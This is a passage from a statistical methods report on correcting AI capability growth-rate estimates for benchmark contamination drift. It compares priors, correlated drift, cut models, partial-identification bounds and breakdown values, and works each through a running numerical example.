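Ten times as many models would narrow the interval from 0.34–0.64 to 0.39–0.59, and an unlimited number would give the same interval to two decimals. That interval is 0.20 wide, compared with 0.22 for the original, which ignored contamination. Even perfect data on model scores would therefore leave a forecaster about as uncertain as the original interval implied.

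Gustafson shows that 95% credible intervals have their stated accuracy on average over the prior. If the true κ were drawn repeatedly from the analyst's prior, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. But for any one true value of κ, an interval based on unlimited data either always contains the true rate or never does. In the running example, the limiting interval contains the true rate only if the true κ is between −0.04 and 0.16. A credible interval can therefore be narrower than the range of rates that the data allow, solely because of the prior.

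### Correlated drift across benchmarks

The model above gives the overall drift κ its own prior. A more obvious way to code it is to give each benchmark a separate prior for its drift and have the model compute the average. This can make the interval far too narrow, even though it looks cautious.

Suppose each κ_b has a prior standard deviation of τ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. One can write each drift as

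κ_b = 0.06 + τ(√ρ z₀ + √(1 − ρ) z_b)

where z₀ is a standard normal variable common to all benchmarks and each z_b belongs to one benchmark. Averaging over B equally weighted benchmarks leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the separate parts by B:

variance of the average drift = τ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/B]

With τ = 0.1 and ten benchmarks:

| ρ | Standard deviation of the average drift | 95% interval for the growth rate |
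|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.36 to 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.27 to 0.71 |

All three rows use the same uncertainty for any single benchmark. The independent priors in the first row also assume that high drift on one benchmark will tend to cancel low drift on another. Adding benchmarks makes the problem with this assumption worse. With forty independent benchmarks, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.016, even though nobody has learned anything about contamination. At ρ = 0.5, it stays at 0.07.

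With τ = 0.1, the running example's two standard deviations for the average, 0.05 and 0.08, correspond to ρ = 0.17 and ρ = 0.6.

A positive ρ is likely. The growing training corpora that Spiesberger and colleagues suspect of inflating scores would affect many benchmarks at once, as would a developer training more heavily on exam-style questions.

Nobody has measured drift on enough benchmarks to estimate the correlation ρ directly. But several analyses from 2026 show how little independent information a set of benchmarks contains. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models, carry about 1.7 independent signals. Two of the six have a correlation of 0.96, and removing one of them, MMLU-Pro, changes the estimate by less than 0.02.

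Benchmarks that all measure capability should correlate, so the more relevant question is how much they still have in common after an analyst adjusts for capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) removed the effect of model size from scores on the same leaderboard, and the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment for release date, using 96 model configurations that each had scores on twelve benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and removing the effect of release date lowered this by 14.9 points. Adjusting for release date removes both real progress and shared drift, so it cannot show how much of either there was.

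Zhu also tested whether a single index captures everything the benchmarks have in common. With linear methods, three factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark better than one did, but with methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. If the linear result is right, the errors of a single-index model are correlated across benchmarks.

The strongest evidence comes from *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions. It tested six ways of organizing the underlying abilities, from a single general factor to a general factor plus correlated factors for each benchmark. All six underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related. The paper concludes that treating benchmarks as independent is untenable.

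These patterns could come from shared skills or question formats as well as from contamination, so they do not give a value for ρ, but they do make zero a poor default. *The Price of Intelligence* tried to estimate the dependence directly from Epoch's frontier scores, but found the matrix of leftover correlations too sparse to analyze because different benchmarks cover different models. The correlation therefore needs its own prior or range.

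Estimating τ while holding ρ fixed creates another problem. The data show how much drift differs between benchmarks, which is τ√(1 − ρ). Suppose these differences have a small standard deviation, 0.02, and the analyst has set ρ to 0.5. The estimate of τ is then about 0.03, which makes the standard deviation of the average drift about 0.02. That standard deviation is small because the benchmarks drift by similar amounts, but a large shared drift would also produce this similarity. Using separate parameters for the shared drift and the spread, as in line 4 of the model, avoids this.

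### Choosing a prior for the drift

Since the posterior for κ matches the prior, the prior deserves most of the analyst's attention. Greenland recommends choosing priors carefully for the parameters that the data cannot identify and spending little effort on the rest, which the data will determine. The prior should be no more informative than the evidence warrants, and it should give a reasonable probability to every value an informed person would consider plausible. Putting half the probability on a drift of exactly zero would fail this standard, because no evidence could justify favoring zero that strongly over 0.01.

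The prior's standard deviation of 0.05 assumes that the gap built up over two years. To include doubt about that period, the prior can give equal probability to one, two and three years, for which κ has means of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04 and standard deviations of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, respectively. The mixture has a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.075, close to the alternative value of 0.08. The growth rate's interval becomes 0.26 to 0.64. The upper end is unchanged, but the lower end falls by 0.08 because a gap that built up in one year implies a fast drift.

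Contamination raises scores, so the amount of inflation must be positive, but its yearly change, κ_b, can be negative. The model therefore should not require every κ_b to be positive. In the running example, restricting the overall drift to positive values modestly changes the interval, from 0.34–0.64 to 0.34–0.61.

Restricting each benchmark's drift to non-negative values has a larger effect on the estimated growth rate. A common choice of prior is the half-normal distribution, a zero-centered normal distribution with its negative half folded over. With a scale of 0.1, its mean is 0.08. The average of ten independent drifts with this prior has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.02. An analyst may use the prior to express vague doubt about each benchmark, but it in effect subtracts about 0.08 from the growth rate and leaves little uncertainty about that correction.

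Contamination varies widely between developers, and the data can support a term for how much better each developer does on exposed benchmarks than on comparison benchmarks. An inflation term that covers all of a developer's scores has the same problem as the shared drift, because better models from that developer would produce the same scores. Hardy and colleagues found that who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variation in leaderboard scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture, but the 9% includes the effects of differences in data, computing power and training methods, most of which affect real ability.

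Developer terms also widen intervals that would otherwise be too narrow. Models from one company often share training data, and many entries on open leaderboards are variants of a few base models. If five companies produce all the frontier models, thirty releases provide far fewer than thirty independent observations of inflation.

**Starting date.** Line 3 lets inflation grow steadily from the start of the data. Inflation could instead start when each benchmark is released, which suits leaked questions but not tuning for a type of task. With this second option, the data provide some information about κ. Suppose inflation grows by 0.1 units a year on each benchmark after its release. Benchmark O dates from 2022 and benchmark N from 2025, and evaluators have run models from every year on both. Among models released between 2022 and 2025, inflation grows on O but not on N, so results on O rise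 relative to those on N by 0.1 units a year. From 2025 on, both inflate at the same pace and the difference stays constant. The Bayesian model can use that change to estimate κ.

The estimate depends on evaluators having run older models on newer benchmarks, which they rarely do. *The Price of Intelligence* planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark, but seven of the ten benchmarks that link its scale across generations were older than nearly all the models. An analyst who uses this clock should report it as the source of the information about κ.

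### Whether growth data should update the drift

A joint model uses the gap between exposed and comparison benchmarks to estimate the drift, and uses the drift to estimate the growth rate. The pattern of growth can also change the estimate of the drift. This is called *feedback*, and it makes the drift estimate worse when the growth part of the model is wrong.

For example, a model that fits a straight line to capability but starts each benchmark's inflation at its release will tend to attribute part of the speed-up that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024 to inflation on the benchmarks that appeared around that time. The drift estimate then rises only because the model does not allow capability growth to accelerate.

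*Cutting feedback* prevents this. The review *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) explains the method for a model with two parts. In the case of drift, Bayes' rule for the full model gives

p(κ | gap data, scores) ∝ p(κ | gap data) × p(scores | κ)

The second factor is the feedback. The cut version drops it, so κ depends only on the gap data. The growth rate still depends on κ, so uncertainty about the drift still widens the growth rate's interval.

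The review demonstrates the benefit on simulated data from 100 groups with ten observations each. The model assumed that group averages varied around zero with a variance of 2, but one group had an average of 10. This mismatch distorted the full model's estimate of the noise within that group. The cut version estimated the noise only from the scatter within groups and was more accurate over 100 repetitions.

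A cut model is generally slow to fit because the analyst has to draw κ from the gap data, run the growth model with κ fixed at that value, keep one draw of r, and then repeat the process with a new κ. In the linear model here, raising κ by 0.01 lowers r by exactly 0.01, so the analyst can instead fit the growth model once with κ = 0 and subtract a new draw of κ from each posterior draw of r. This also works with published posterior draws, as long as κ represents drift shared by all benchmarks and is in the same units as r.

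If the growth rate has a flat prior and inflation follows line 3, feedback makes no difference, because p(scores | κ) is the same for every κ. Feedback matters once the analyst adds an informative prior for growth, a starting date for inflation or a restriction on the shape of the trend.

It is an open question how wrong a model must be before cutting gives better results. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) shows that the cut version performs better when the suspect part is badly wrong. When it is only slightly wrong, the two versions have similar centers and the full one is narrower, so it is unclear which to prefer. For contamination drift, cutting is the safer default because the gap data are evidence about inflation, however weak, while growth data affect κ only through assumptions about how progress should look. An exception is when many older models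 have scores on newer benchmarks. Fitting both versions is worthwhile in any case, because a large difference between their estimates of κ points to an assumption that needs checking.

Cutting feedback doesn't remove the correlation that can arise when the analyst estimates the gap and the growth rate from the same scores, so the analyst still has to deal with that correlation separately.

### The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data

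*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a joint model to METR's data, although not one for contamination. METR first estimates a time horizon for each AI model and then fits a line to the horizons. The reanalysis estimates everything in one step. Each task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, and it includes a random amount because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Each AI model's ability follows a trend over release dates. The version with a straight-line trend produced the doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1) mentioned earlier.

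The author considers that interval too narrow because the model treats the human task times as known. A fuller version would treat each task's true time as another unknown and the recorded time as a noisy measurement of it. The author lacked the raw data for this. The published data has only one time per task, often the average of two or three successful attempts.

A statistician who works with METR pointed out in a comment that the reanalysis uses the same random term for tasks with measured human times and tasks with only estimated ones, so errors in the estimates look like real differences in difficulty. Similarly, inflation shows up as capability or noise in a model without an inflation term.

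Errors in task times are easier to deal with than shared drift, because more human attempts would measure them. The reanalysis also contains a quantity that behaves like κ. One version of the model let ability grow to infinity at a future date and estimated that date. The posterior for the date hardly moved from the prior, so the author concluded that the data contain no information about it.

The shape of the trend was nearly as uncertain. Four curves fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts for when AI would complete tasks that take a human 125 years. The straight line gave an interval from June 2031 to October 2033, while a curve with accelerating growth gave July 2028 to March 2032. The author did not test other priors and did not expect them to matter much with so much data. That expectation is reasonable for quantities such as the straight-line doubling time,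 but would not be for a drift term. The reanalysis has no drift term, so its 4.3 months is a measured doubling time that still includes any contamination drift.

### Checking the model

**Comparing the prior and posterior for κ.** The blog post *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) treats identification as a matter of degree and suggests measuring it by how far the posterior is from the prior. Plotting both distributions for κ on the same axes makes this distance visible. In the basic model they should coincide, and anyone reporting the result should then call the drift an assumption instead of an estimate.

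If the prior and posterior for κ differ, the analyst needs to find out why before treating the change as evidence about contamination. Suppose the analyst thinks true growth is probably around 0.40 and gives r a normal prior with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.10. The measured rate of 0.55 is then higher than expected, and the model attributes part of the excess to inflation. The mean of κ rises from 0.06 to 0.07 and its standard deviation falls from 0.050 to 0.046. These changes come from combining an opinion about growth with an opinion about inflation, not from new evidence of contamination.

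Simulating data with a known drift tests the code. The analyst generates scores from the model with chosen values of r and κ, deletes the same scores that are missing from the real data, and fits the model to the rest. The posterior for r + κ should center on the right value. If it doesn't, the code has a mistake. The analyst then draws many values of κ from the prior, simulates a dataset for each, and fits the model to each dataset. About 95% of the 95% intervals for r should contain the true value.

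It also helps to simulate a drift that is unlikely under the prior. The next table shows how often the 95% interval contains the true growth rate with the running example's prior, which has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| True κ | With the present data | With ten times as many models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 0.20 | 55% | 2% |

A drift of 0.20 is nearly three standard deviations above the prior mean. Adding models narrows the interval but leaves it centered 0.14 too high, so it contains the true rate less often.

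**Refit under other priors.** This check tells readers the most, and with draws of g already available it takes a few seconds. For the running example:

| Prior for the drift | Growth rate, units a year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.06, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.49 (0.34 to 0.64) | 4.6 (3.5 to 6.6) |
| The same, positive values only | 0.48 (0.34 to 0.61) | 4.7 (3.7 to 6.6) |
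| Normal, mean 0.06, standard deviation 0.08 | 0.49 (0.30 to 0.68) | 4.6 (3.3 to 7.5) |
| Gap built up over one, two or three years | 0.48 (0.26 to 0.64) | 4.7 (3.5 to 8.5) |
| Ten independent half-normal drifts, scale 0.1 | 0.47 (0.35 to 0.59) | 4.8 (3.8 to 6.4) |

The central estimates barely differ, but the interval widths range from 0.24 to 0.38. The independent half-normal priors, which have the least support, give the narrowest interval. A forecaster who shows only one row should justify that row's prior.

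Refitting without suspicious benchmarks is a useful addition if the analyst compares the estimated rates rather than the model rankings, because contamination can change the gaps between models without changing their order. *The Price of Intelligence* found that six of the nine benchmarks it could test behaved differently for models from different years, which is consistent with contamination but could have other causes. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998). But in the analysis that treated capability scores as exact, it reduced the estimated yearly fall in quality-adjusted AI prices from 0.89 to 0.38 on a logarithmic scale.

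## Bounding the growth rate without a prior

A prior assigns a probability to every possible value of the contamination drift, κ, and benchmark scores provide almost no information for correcting it. Some analysts can defend a range for κ, such as the 0 to 0.12 units a year derived earlier from the gap between reported and unreported benchmarks, but have no reason to consider one value in that range more probable than another. They can still bound the growth rate using the range alone.

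Economists call this situation *partial identification*, meaning that data and stated assumptions confine a quantity to a range but cannot single out a value. The economist Charles Manski, who developed much of the theory, begins *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) with the premise that any conclusion about a population requires assumptions as well as data. He separates two problems: what an analyst could learn from unlimited data under the stated assumptions, and how much uncertainty a finite sample adds. For the growth rate, κ belongs to the first problem and the standard error of 0.056 to the second.

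### Bounds on a contaminated score

*Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) shows what can be learned from data when some observations are wrong and nobody knows which. The analyst needs only an upper limit, λ, on the share of wrong observations.

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 benchmark questions correctly, a score of 80%, and leaks affected at most 50 of its answers, so λ is 10%. Without further assumptions, its clean score could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It would be 70% if the model got all 50 right only because it had seen the questions, since that leaves 350 correct answers. It would be 90% if the leaked versions contained wrong answers and the model failed 50 questions it could otherwise have solved.

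The bounds are narrower if the leaked questions are a random selection, because the other 450 are then representative of the whole test. If the model got all 50 leaked questions right, it solved 350 of the other 450, or 78%. If it got all 50 wrong, it solved 400 of the 450, or 89%. For an observed score s, the general formulas are

any questions may have leaked: s − λ to s + λ

leaks are random: (s − λ)/(1 − λ) to s/(1 − λ)

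with both ranges cut off at 0 and 1. Horowitz and Manski call the data "corrupted" in the first formula and "contaminated" in the second.

Leaks normally raise a model's score. If an analyst assumes that they never lower it, the observed score becomes the upper bound, and the range is 70% to 80% for arbitrary leaks and 78% to 80% for random ones. Assuming randomness therefore narrows the range considerably, but the assumption may well be wrong, since hard questions could be discussed online more than easy ones.

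The limit λ has to cover every answer that contamination changed, and there can be more of these than leaked questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found that leaks can also raise scores on a benchmark's unseen questions, so counting matched strings in the training data would give too small a λ.

Bounds of this kind can be wide even with good data. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), an earlier version of the same paper, applies them to US household incomes. The Census Bureau reported that 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000 in 1989, but it had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households. If those households could have had any income at all, the true share was between 39.4% and 63.6%.

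Horowitz and Manski reject reporting only the 51.5% as a way to avoid choosing λ, because without a limit on the errors nobody can tell how far the estimate might be from the truth. A growth rate published without a range for contamination has the same problem.

### From a score to a growth rate

A limit on the share of affected answers is a poor way to bound a trend. For example, two models released two years apart might score 50% and 80% on a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a known difficulty, with leaks having helped on at most 10% of each model's answers. The clean scores could then be as low as 40% and 70%, which would lower the capability estimates by 0.20 and 0.27 units.

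The drift on this benchmark was 0.13 units a year if leaks helped only the newer model, and −0.10 if they helped only the older one. The growth rate depends on the difference between the two models' inflation, and limiting each one separately allows for the most extreme difference in either direction. Equal leakage would have nearly canceled out, but the bounds must also hold if leakage was unequal.

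It is more informative to put a range on κ itself. If the measured rate is g and κ lies between κ_min and κ_max, then

g − κ_max ≤ true rate ≤ g − κ_min

With g = 0.55 and κ from 0 to 0.12, the true rate is between 0.43 and 0.55 units a year, and the doubling time is between 4.1 and 5.2 months. These bounds assume that g is known exactly. Including more models would make the estimate of g more precise, but the range for the true rate would still be 0.12 wide.

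If the drift on every benchmark is between 0 and 0.12, the weighted average is too, regardless of how many benchmarks there are or how strongly their drifts are correlated. Putting independent priors on each benchmark's drift, by contrast, assumes that high and low values tend to cancel.

### Covering the range or covering the true value

Both ends of the range depend on the measured rate, so the range needs its own confidence interval. The obvious choice is to cover the whole range by extending each end by 1.96 standard errors, or 0.11. This outer interval runs from 0.32 to 0.66 units a year, or doubling times of 3.4 to 7.0 months. In 95% of repeated studies, an interval built this way would contain every growth rate between the true bounds.

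Most forecasters only need an interval that covers the true growth rate, which is a single point in the range. Whenever the outer interval contains the whole range, it also contains the true rate, so it covers the true rate more often than necessary. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) shows that a shorter interval can be enough.

Suppose κ is 0.12, so the true rate is at the bottom of the range. The outer interval lies entirely above the true rate if the measured rate is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which happens 2.5% of the time. It lies entirely below the true rate only if the measured rate is about four standard errors too low, which almost never happens. The outer interval therefore covers the true rate 97.5% of the time.

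Imbens and Manski use the spare 2.5%. Since the true value can be close to only one end of a wide range, the full 5% risk of error can go to that end, which lowers the critical value from 1.96 to 1.645. The analyst doesn't know which end that is, so they use 1.645 at both. *More on confidence intervals for partially identified parameters* (Stoye, 2009) extended this analysis. As Stoye puts it in a draft, a 90% interval for the range is a 95% interval for the true value.

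This shortcut fails when the range is narrow. If κ were known to be exactly 0.06, the usual interval for the growth rate would be 0.22 wide. If κ were only known to be between 0.060 and 0.061, using 1.645 at both ends would give an interval 0.185 wide. The interval should not get shorter when we know slightly less about κ.

The solution is a critical value, c, that depends on the width of the range. Let Δ be that width and σ the standard error of each end. When the true rate is at the bottom of the range, the interval contains it unless the measured rate is more than c standard errors too high or more than c + Δ/σ too low. Setting the probability of avoiding both errors to 95% gives

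Φ(c + Δ/σ) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. By symmetry, the same equation holds at the top of the range, and coverage is higher everywhere in between.

The equation gives the usual 1.96 when Δ is zero, 1.77 when Δ is half a standard error, 1.68 when it is one standard error and 1.65 when it is two. In the running example, Δ/σ is 0.12/0.056 = 2.1, so c is about 1.65. The interval is 0.34 to 0.64 units a year, or 3.5 to 6.7 months. To two decimals, it happens to match the credible interval from the normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.05.

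The interval is guaranteed to have at least 95% coverage for any κ within the range. If κ is 0.06, in the middle, the interval contains the true rate 99% of the time. The guarantee does not extend outside the range. If κ is 0.20, coverage falls to 59%, and with unlimited data the interval would never contain the true rate.

### When the range is an estimate

The calculation above treats the limits of 0 and 0.12 as fixed. An analyst could instead estimate the upper limit from the gap between reported and unreported benchmarks. If that gap built up over one year, κ is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.10. If this estimate is used as the upper limit and its error is independent of the error in the measured rate, the lower bound of 0.43 on growth has a standard error of √(0.056² + 0.10²) = 0.115. The upper bound of 0.55 still has a standard error of 0.056.

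In this case, Imbens and Manski put the larger standard error into the equation and then extend each end by c times its own standard error. Here c is 1.68, and the interval becomes 0.24 to 0.64. The slowest growth rate in that interval corresponds to a doubling time of more than nine months, compared with 6.7 months when the limit of 0.12 is treated as known.

Stoye found a hidden assumption in Imbens and Manski's proof for estimated widths. The proof requires the estimated width to approach the true width much faster than ordinary estimates do when the true width is close to zero. That condition holds in their example of a survey with missing answers, where the estimated width is exactly zero if everyone answers. It generally fails when the two ends are estimated from separate pieces of noisy evidence, as they are for a drift estimated from a gap.

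The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains Stoye's remedy, which is to test first whether the bounds are close together. If they are, the analyst calculates the critical values as if the width were zero, which makes the interval more conservative. The remedy is unnecessary when the analyst has assumed both limits for κ, because the width is then known.

Estimated bounds can also cross. Suppose one comparison implies a drift of at least 0.08 and another implies a drift of at most 0.05. Either sampling error made the estimates cross, or one of the assumptions is false. Stoye's 2009 interval can be empty in such cases, which is a sign that an assumption may be false. For forecasters who must report an interval anyway, Stoye (2020), *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, recommends combining a 90% interval for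 the range with a 95% interval for a single "pseudotrue" value, which stays well defined even if the assumptions are wrong. The union of the two intervals has 95% coverage in most cases.

### What narrower bounds cost

Analysts can narrow the bounds by assuming more about how contamination behaves. The next table shows how several assumptions affect the running example. The intervals are Imbens–Manski intervals, and the rows on an earlier period use a hypothetical past drift of 0.03 units a year.

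| Assumption | κ, units a year | Bounds on growth | 95% interval for the true rate | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 to 0.12 | 0.43 to 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.64 | 3.5 to 6.7 |
| Inflation may also have fallen, by up to 0.04 a year | −0.04 to 0.12 | 0.43 to 0.59 | 0.34 to 0.68 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| Inflation has not fallen, and drift is at most twice that of an earlier period | 0 to 0.06 | 0.49 to 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 3.5 to 5.7 |
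| Inflation has not fallen, and drift is no larger than in an earlier period | 0 to 0.03 | 0.52 to 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.65 | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| Benchmarks with 37% of the weight are clean | 0 to 0.08 | 0.47 to 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.64 | 3.5 to 5.9 |

Assumptions that limit how fast inflation grew affect mainly the slow end of the interval. (The fast end rises from 0.64 to 0.65 in one row only because a narrower range needs a larger critical value.)

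The plausible assumption that inflation is never negative does not by itself limit κ, the yearly change in inflation, which can be positive or negative.

If average inflation is now at most 0.24 units and was not negative two years ago, κ can't exceed 0.12. The lower limit of zero on κ requires the separate assumption that inflation has not fallen. Without that assumption, the upper end of the interval rises to 0.68 (second row of the table), so growth could be faster than the uncorrected rate suggests.

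**Drift is no larger than it used to be.** This idea comes from research on the effects of policies. To estimate a new law's effect, economists often compare changes in the places that adopted it with changes elsewhere. The comparison is valid if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) replaces that assumption with a limit on how far the two trends can differ.

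One of their restrictions uses the years before the law, when any difference in trends must have another cause. It assumes that the trends diverge from one period to the next by at most M times the largest divergence in those earlier years. Rambachan and Roth suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when the periods before and after are of similar length. They also recommend repeating the analysis with larger values to show which conclusions depend on M. For the growth rate, the corresponding restriction is that today's drift is at most M times an earlier one. With an earlier drift of 0.03, M = 1 and M = 2 give the two narrow ranges in the table, and M = 4 gives the original range of 0 to 0.12.

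The analogy is imperfect because a law has no effect before it exists, so the earlier data reveal the bias directly. But AI capabilities were growing in every period, so benchmark scores alone can't show drift in any of them. Earlier drift has to be estimated from a separate comparison, such as running archived models on newly written questions that match an old test. That estimate would have its own sampling error. Rambachan and Roth's intervals account for the corresponding error in the earlier differences in trends.

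They also consider biases whose yearly change, κ, can itself change by no more than a fixed amount each year. If κ was 0.03 in one year and can change by at most 0.03 a year, it is between 0 and 0.06 in the next year and between −0.03 and 0.09 in the year after. Setting the permitted change to zero would keep κ at its earlier value, as a plug-in correction does.

It is reasonable to assume gradual change when leaks spread as training corpora grow, but less so if a developer suddenly starts training on a particular kind of test. The rise in exposure to Terminal-Bench between the two Kimi models looks more like a jump. Changes in training methods also make the past a weaker guide, so anyone using M = 1 should explain why developers' incentives and data filtering have stayed much the same.

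**Some benchmarks are clean.** If the exposed benchmarks have a total weight of 0.63 and a drift between 0 and 0.12 a year, and the rest have no drift, the overall drift is at most 0.63 × 0.12 ≈ 0.08 a year. This assumes that neither tuning nor leaked questions add to inflation on the clean benchmarks over time. If inflation on those benchmarks grew by 0.04 a year, the limit would be about 0.09.

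An analyst with truly clean benchmarks may not need bounds. Fitting the trend to those benchmarks alone gives a growth rate without drift, although with a larger standard error. Bounds are more useful when the clean benchmarks are too few, or have results for too few older models, to support a trend by themselves. If too few older models have results, however, the clean benchmarks should have less weight in the calculation than their share of the benchmarks, because the fit can adjust their difficulty to match inflated scores.

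### The dispute over priors

Bayesians and users of bounds disagree about how to handle what the data cannot settle. With enough data, the choice of prior usually stops mattering, and credible intervals agree with confidence intervals. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that the two kinds of interval differ under partial identification, even in large samples. Bayesian intervals then leave out parts of the estimated range, while frequentist intervals extend beyond it.

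The running example shows how much this can matter:

| Treatment of κ | 95% interval, present data | 95% interval, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Range of 0 to 0.12, outer interval | 0.32 to 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| One uniform prior from 0 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.62 | 0.433 to 0.547 |
| Average of ten independent drifts, each uniform from 0 to 0.12 | 0.38 to 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

A uniform prior excludes only the extreme 2.5% at each end of the range. The independent priors exclude almost two thirds of the range, although they allow the same values for every benchmark and no data support the exclusion. A prior that extends beyond the range can instead produce an interval wider than the bounds. For example, the normal prior with a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.05 puts 23% of its probability outside 0 to 0.12, and its interval with unlimited data is 0.39 to 0.59.

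Someone who uses bounds would call an interval overconfident if it excludes growth rates that the data can't rule out. If κ is really 0.12, the interval from the uniform prior contains the true rate 89% of the time with present data and never with unlimited data. A Bayesian would answer that coverage still averages 95% over the prior, but that average is reassuring only to someone who believes the prior.

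The argument for using a prior is that a range treats extreme values the same as likely ones. If no benchmark's drift can exceed 0.12, the overall score can drift by 0.12 only if every benchmark is at its limit. An analyst might reasonably consider this much less likely than a mixture of high and low drifts, but bounds can't reflect that judgment. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) defends the Bayesian practice of using the data to locate the range and the prior to weight the values within it. Useful prior information can then improve the estimate. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* (2010) also considers it an advantage that a posterior distribution describes the inside of the range as well as its ends.

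That advantage matters to a forecaster who has to give probabilities, because the bounds don't give the probability that growth is below 0.45. But the advantage is only as good as the prior, and the evidence for κ is a statistically insignificant gap and a guess about how long it took to build up. The choice of limits is also a strong judgment. A range of 0 to 0.12 treats 0.12 as fully possible and 0.13 as impossible, which few people would believe.

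A middle course is to use many priors at once. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2021) splits the prior into the part that data can revise and the part that they can't. In the running example, the analyst uses a single ordinary prior for the measured rate g but considers every possible distribution for κ on 0 to 0.12, including those in which κ depends on g. Each distribution gives a different posterior for the growth rate, and the analyst reports what holds for all of them.

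The posterior means range from 0.43 to 0.55, the same as the bounds. The method also gives a lower and an upper probability for any statement, such as that the true growth rate is above 0.40. If all the probability is on κ = 0.12, this requires g to be above 0.52, which has a probability of 70%. If it is all on κ = 0, the probability is over 99%. An analyst can therefore report a probability of at least 70% whatever one believes about κ within the range. The uniform prior gives 91%, and the increase over 70% comes entirely from the prior.

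Giacomini and Kitagawa also define a *robust credible region*, an interval that has at least the stated probability under every posterior in the collection. In the running example, the 95% region is 0.32 to 0.66, the same as the outer interval. The two match because the collection includes priors that put the true rate at whichever end of the range falls outside a shorter interval. If the analyst admits only priors in which κ is independent of g, the Imbens–Manski interval of 0.34 to 0.64 is enough.

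Giacomini and Kitagawa take no position on whether researchers should use one prior or many. They recommend reporting the robust results alongside or instead of the standard ones, because comparing the two shows how much information comes from the data and assumptions and how much the prior adds. When they did this for a model of how monetary policy affects the economy, they found that restrictions on the signs of the effects provided little information on their own, and that the standard Bayesian results had depended largely on the choice of prior.

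*Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) finds that robust intervals are similar to standard single-prior intervals for the effects of oil supply shocks, where the assumptions already confine the answers to narrow ranges. For the growth rate, with present data, the interval is 0.26 wide under the uniform prior and 0.34 wide under the robust method. Adopting the uniform prior therefore narrows the robust interval by about a quarter without any new evidence about contamination.

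## Stating how much contamination would overturn a conclusion

In the fourth approach, the analyst takes a claim about growth, such as "the doubling time is under six months", and calculates its *breakdown value*, the smallest contamination drift, κ, at which the claim no longer holds. Readers can compare that value with what they believe about contamination. Plug-in corrections, priors and bounds all require the analyst to put a number or a range on κ before drawing any conclusion about growth.

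*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) describes this as finding the weakest assumptions that still support a fixed conclusion. With unlimited data, this gives the same information as bounds. If a drift of up to 0.12 units a year leaves growth between 0.43 and 0.55, then the claim "growth is at least 0.43" has a breakdown value of 0.12, the largest drift at which it still holds. With limited data, the breakdown value is easier to handle than bounds because it is the gap between the measured growth rate and the threshold. Benchmark scores determine that gap but not the true growth rate, so an ordinary confidence interval is enough.

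### Calculating a breakdown value

1. State the claim as a threshold for the true growth rate.
2. Subtract the threshold from the measured growth rate. This gives the breakdown value for the point estimate.
3. Subtract the threshold from the confidence limit nearest to it. This gives the breakdown value for the confidence limit, which is smaller.
4. Compare both values with evidence on actual drift.

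A vague claim, such as "AI is progressing quickly", has no breakdown value because it has no threshold. If step 3 gives a negative number, sampling error alone puts the claim in doubt.

Subtraction is enough in this linear model. In a more complicated model, the analyst can rerun the whole analysis with κ fixed at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on until the confidence limit crosses the threshold. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) uses a similar search to find combinations of two unknown biases at which a 95% confidence interval just reaches zero.

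### Is the doubling time under six months?

In the running example, a doubling time under six months requires growth above 2.254/6 = 0.376 units a year. The measured rate is 0.55 (0.44 to 0.66).

The point estimate fails at κ = 0.55 − 0.376 = 0.174 units a year, which is 32% of measured growth. The confidence limit fails at 0.44 − 0.376 = 0.064, or 12%. (The interval that Ho and colleagues published starts at 0.45, which would raise the second value to 0.074.)

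The evidence on drift gave a central estimate of 0.06 and a range of 0 to 0.12. The point estimate therefore supports the claim at every drift in that range, but the lower confidence limit would support it by only 0.004 units a year if κ were known to be exactly 0.06. With a standard error of 0.05 in κ, the claim fails, because the interval for the growth rate then extends down to 0.34, or a doubling time of 6.6 months.

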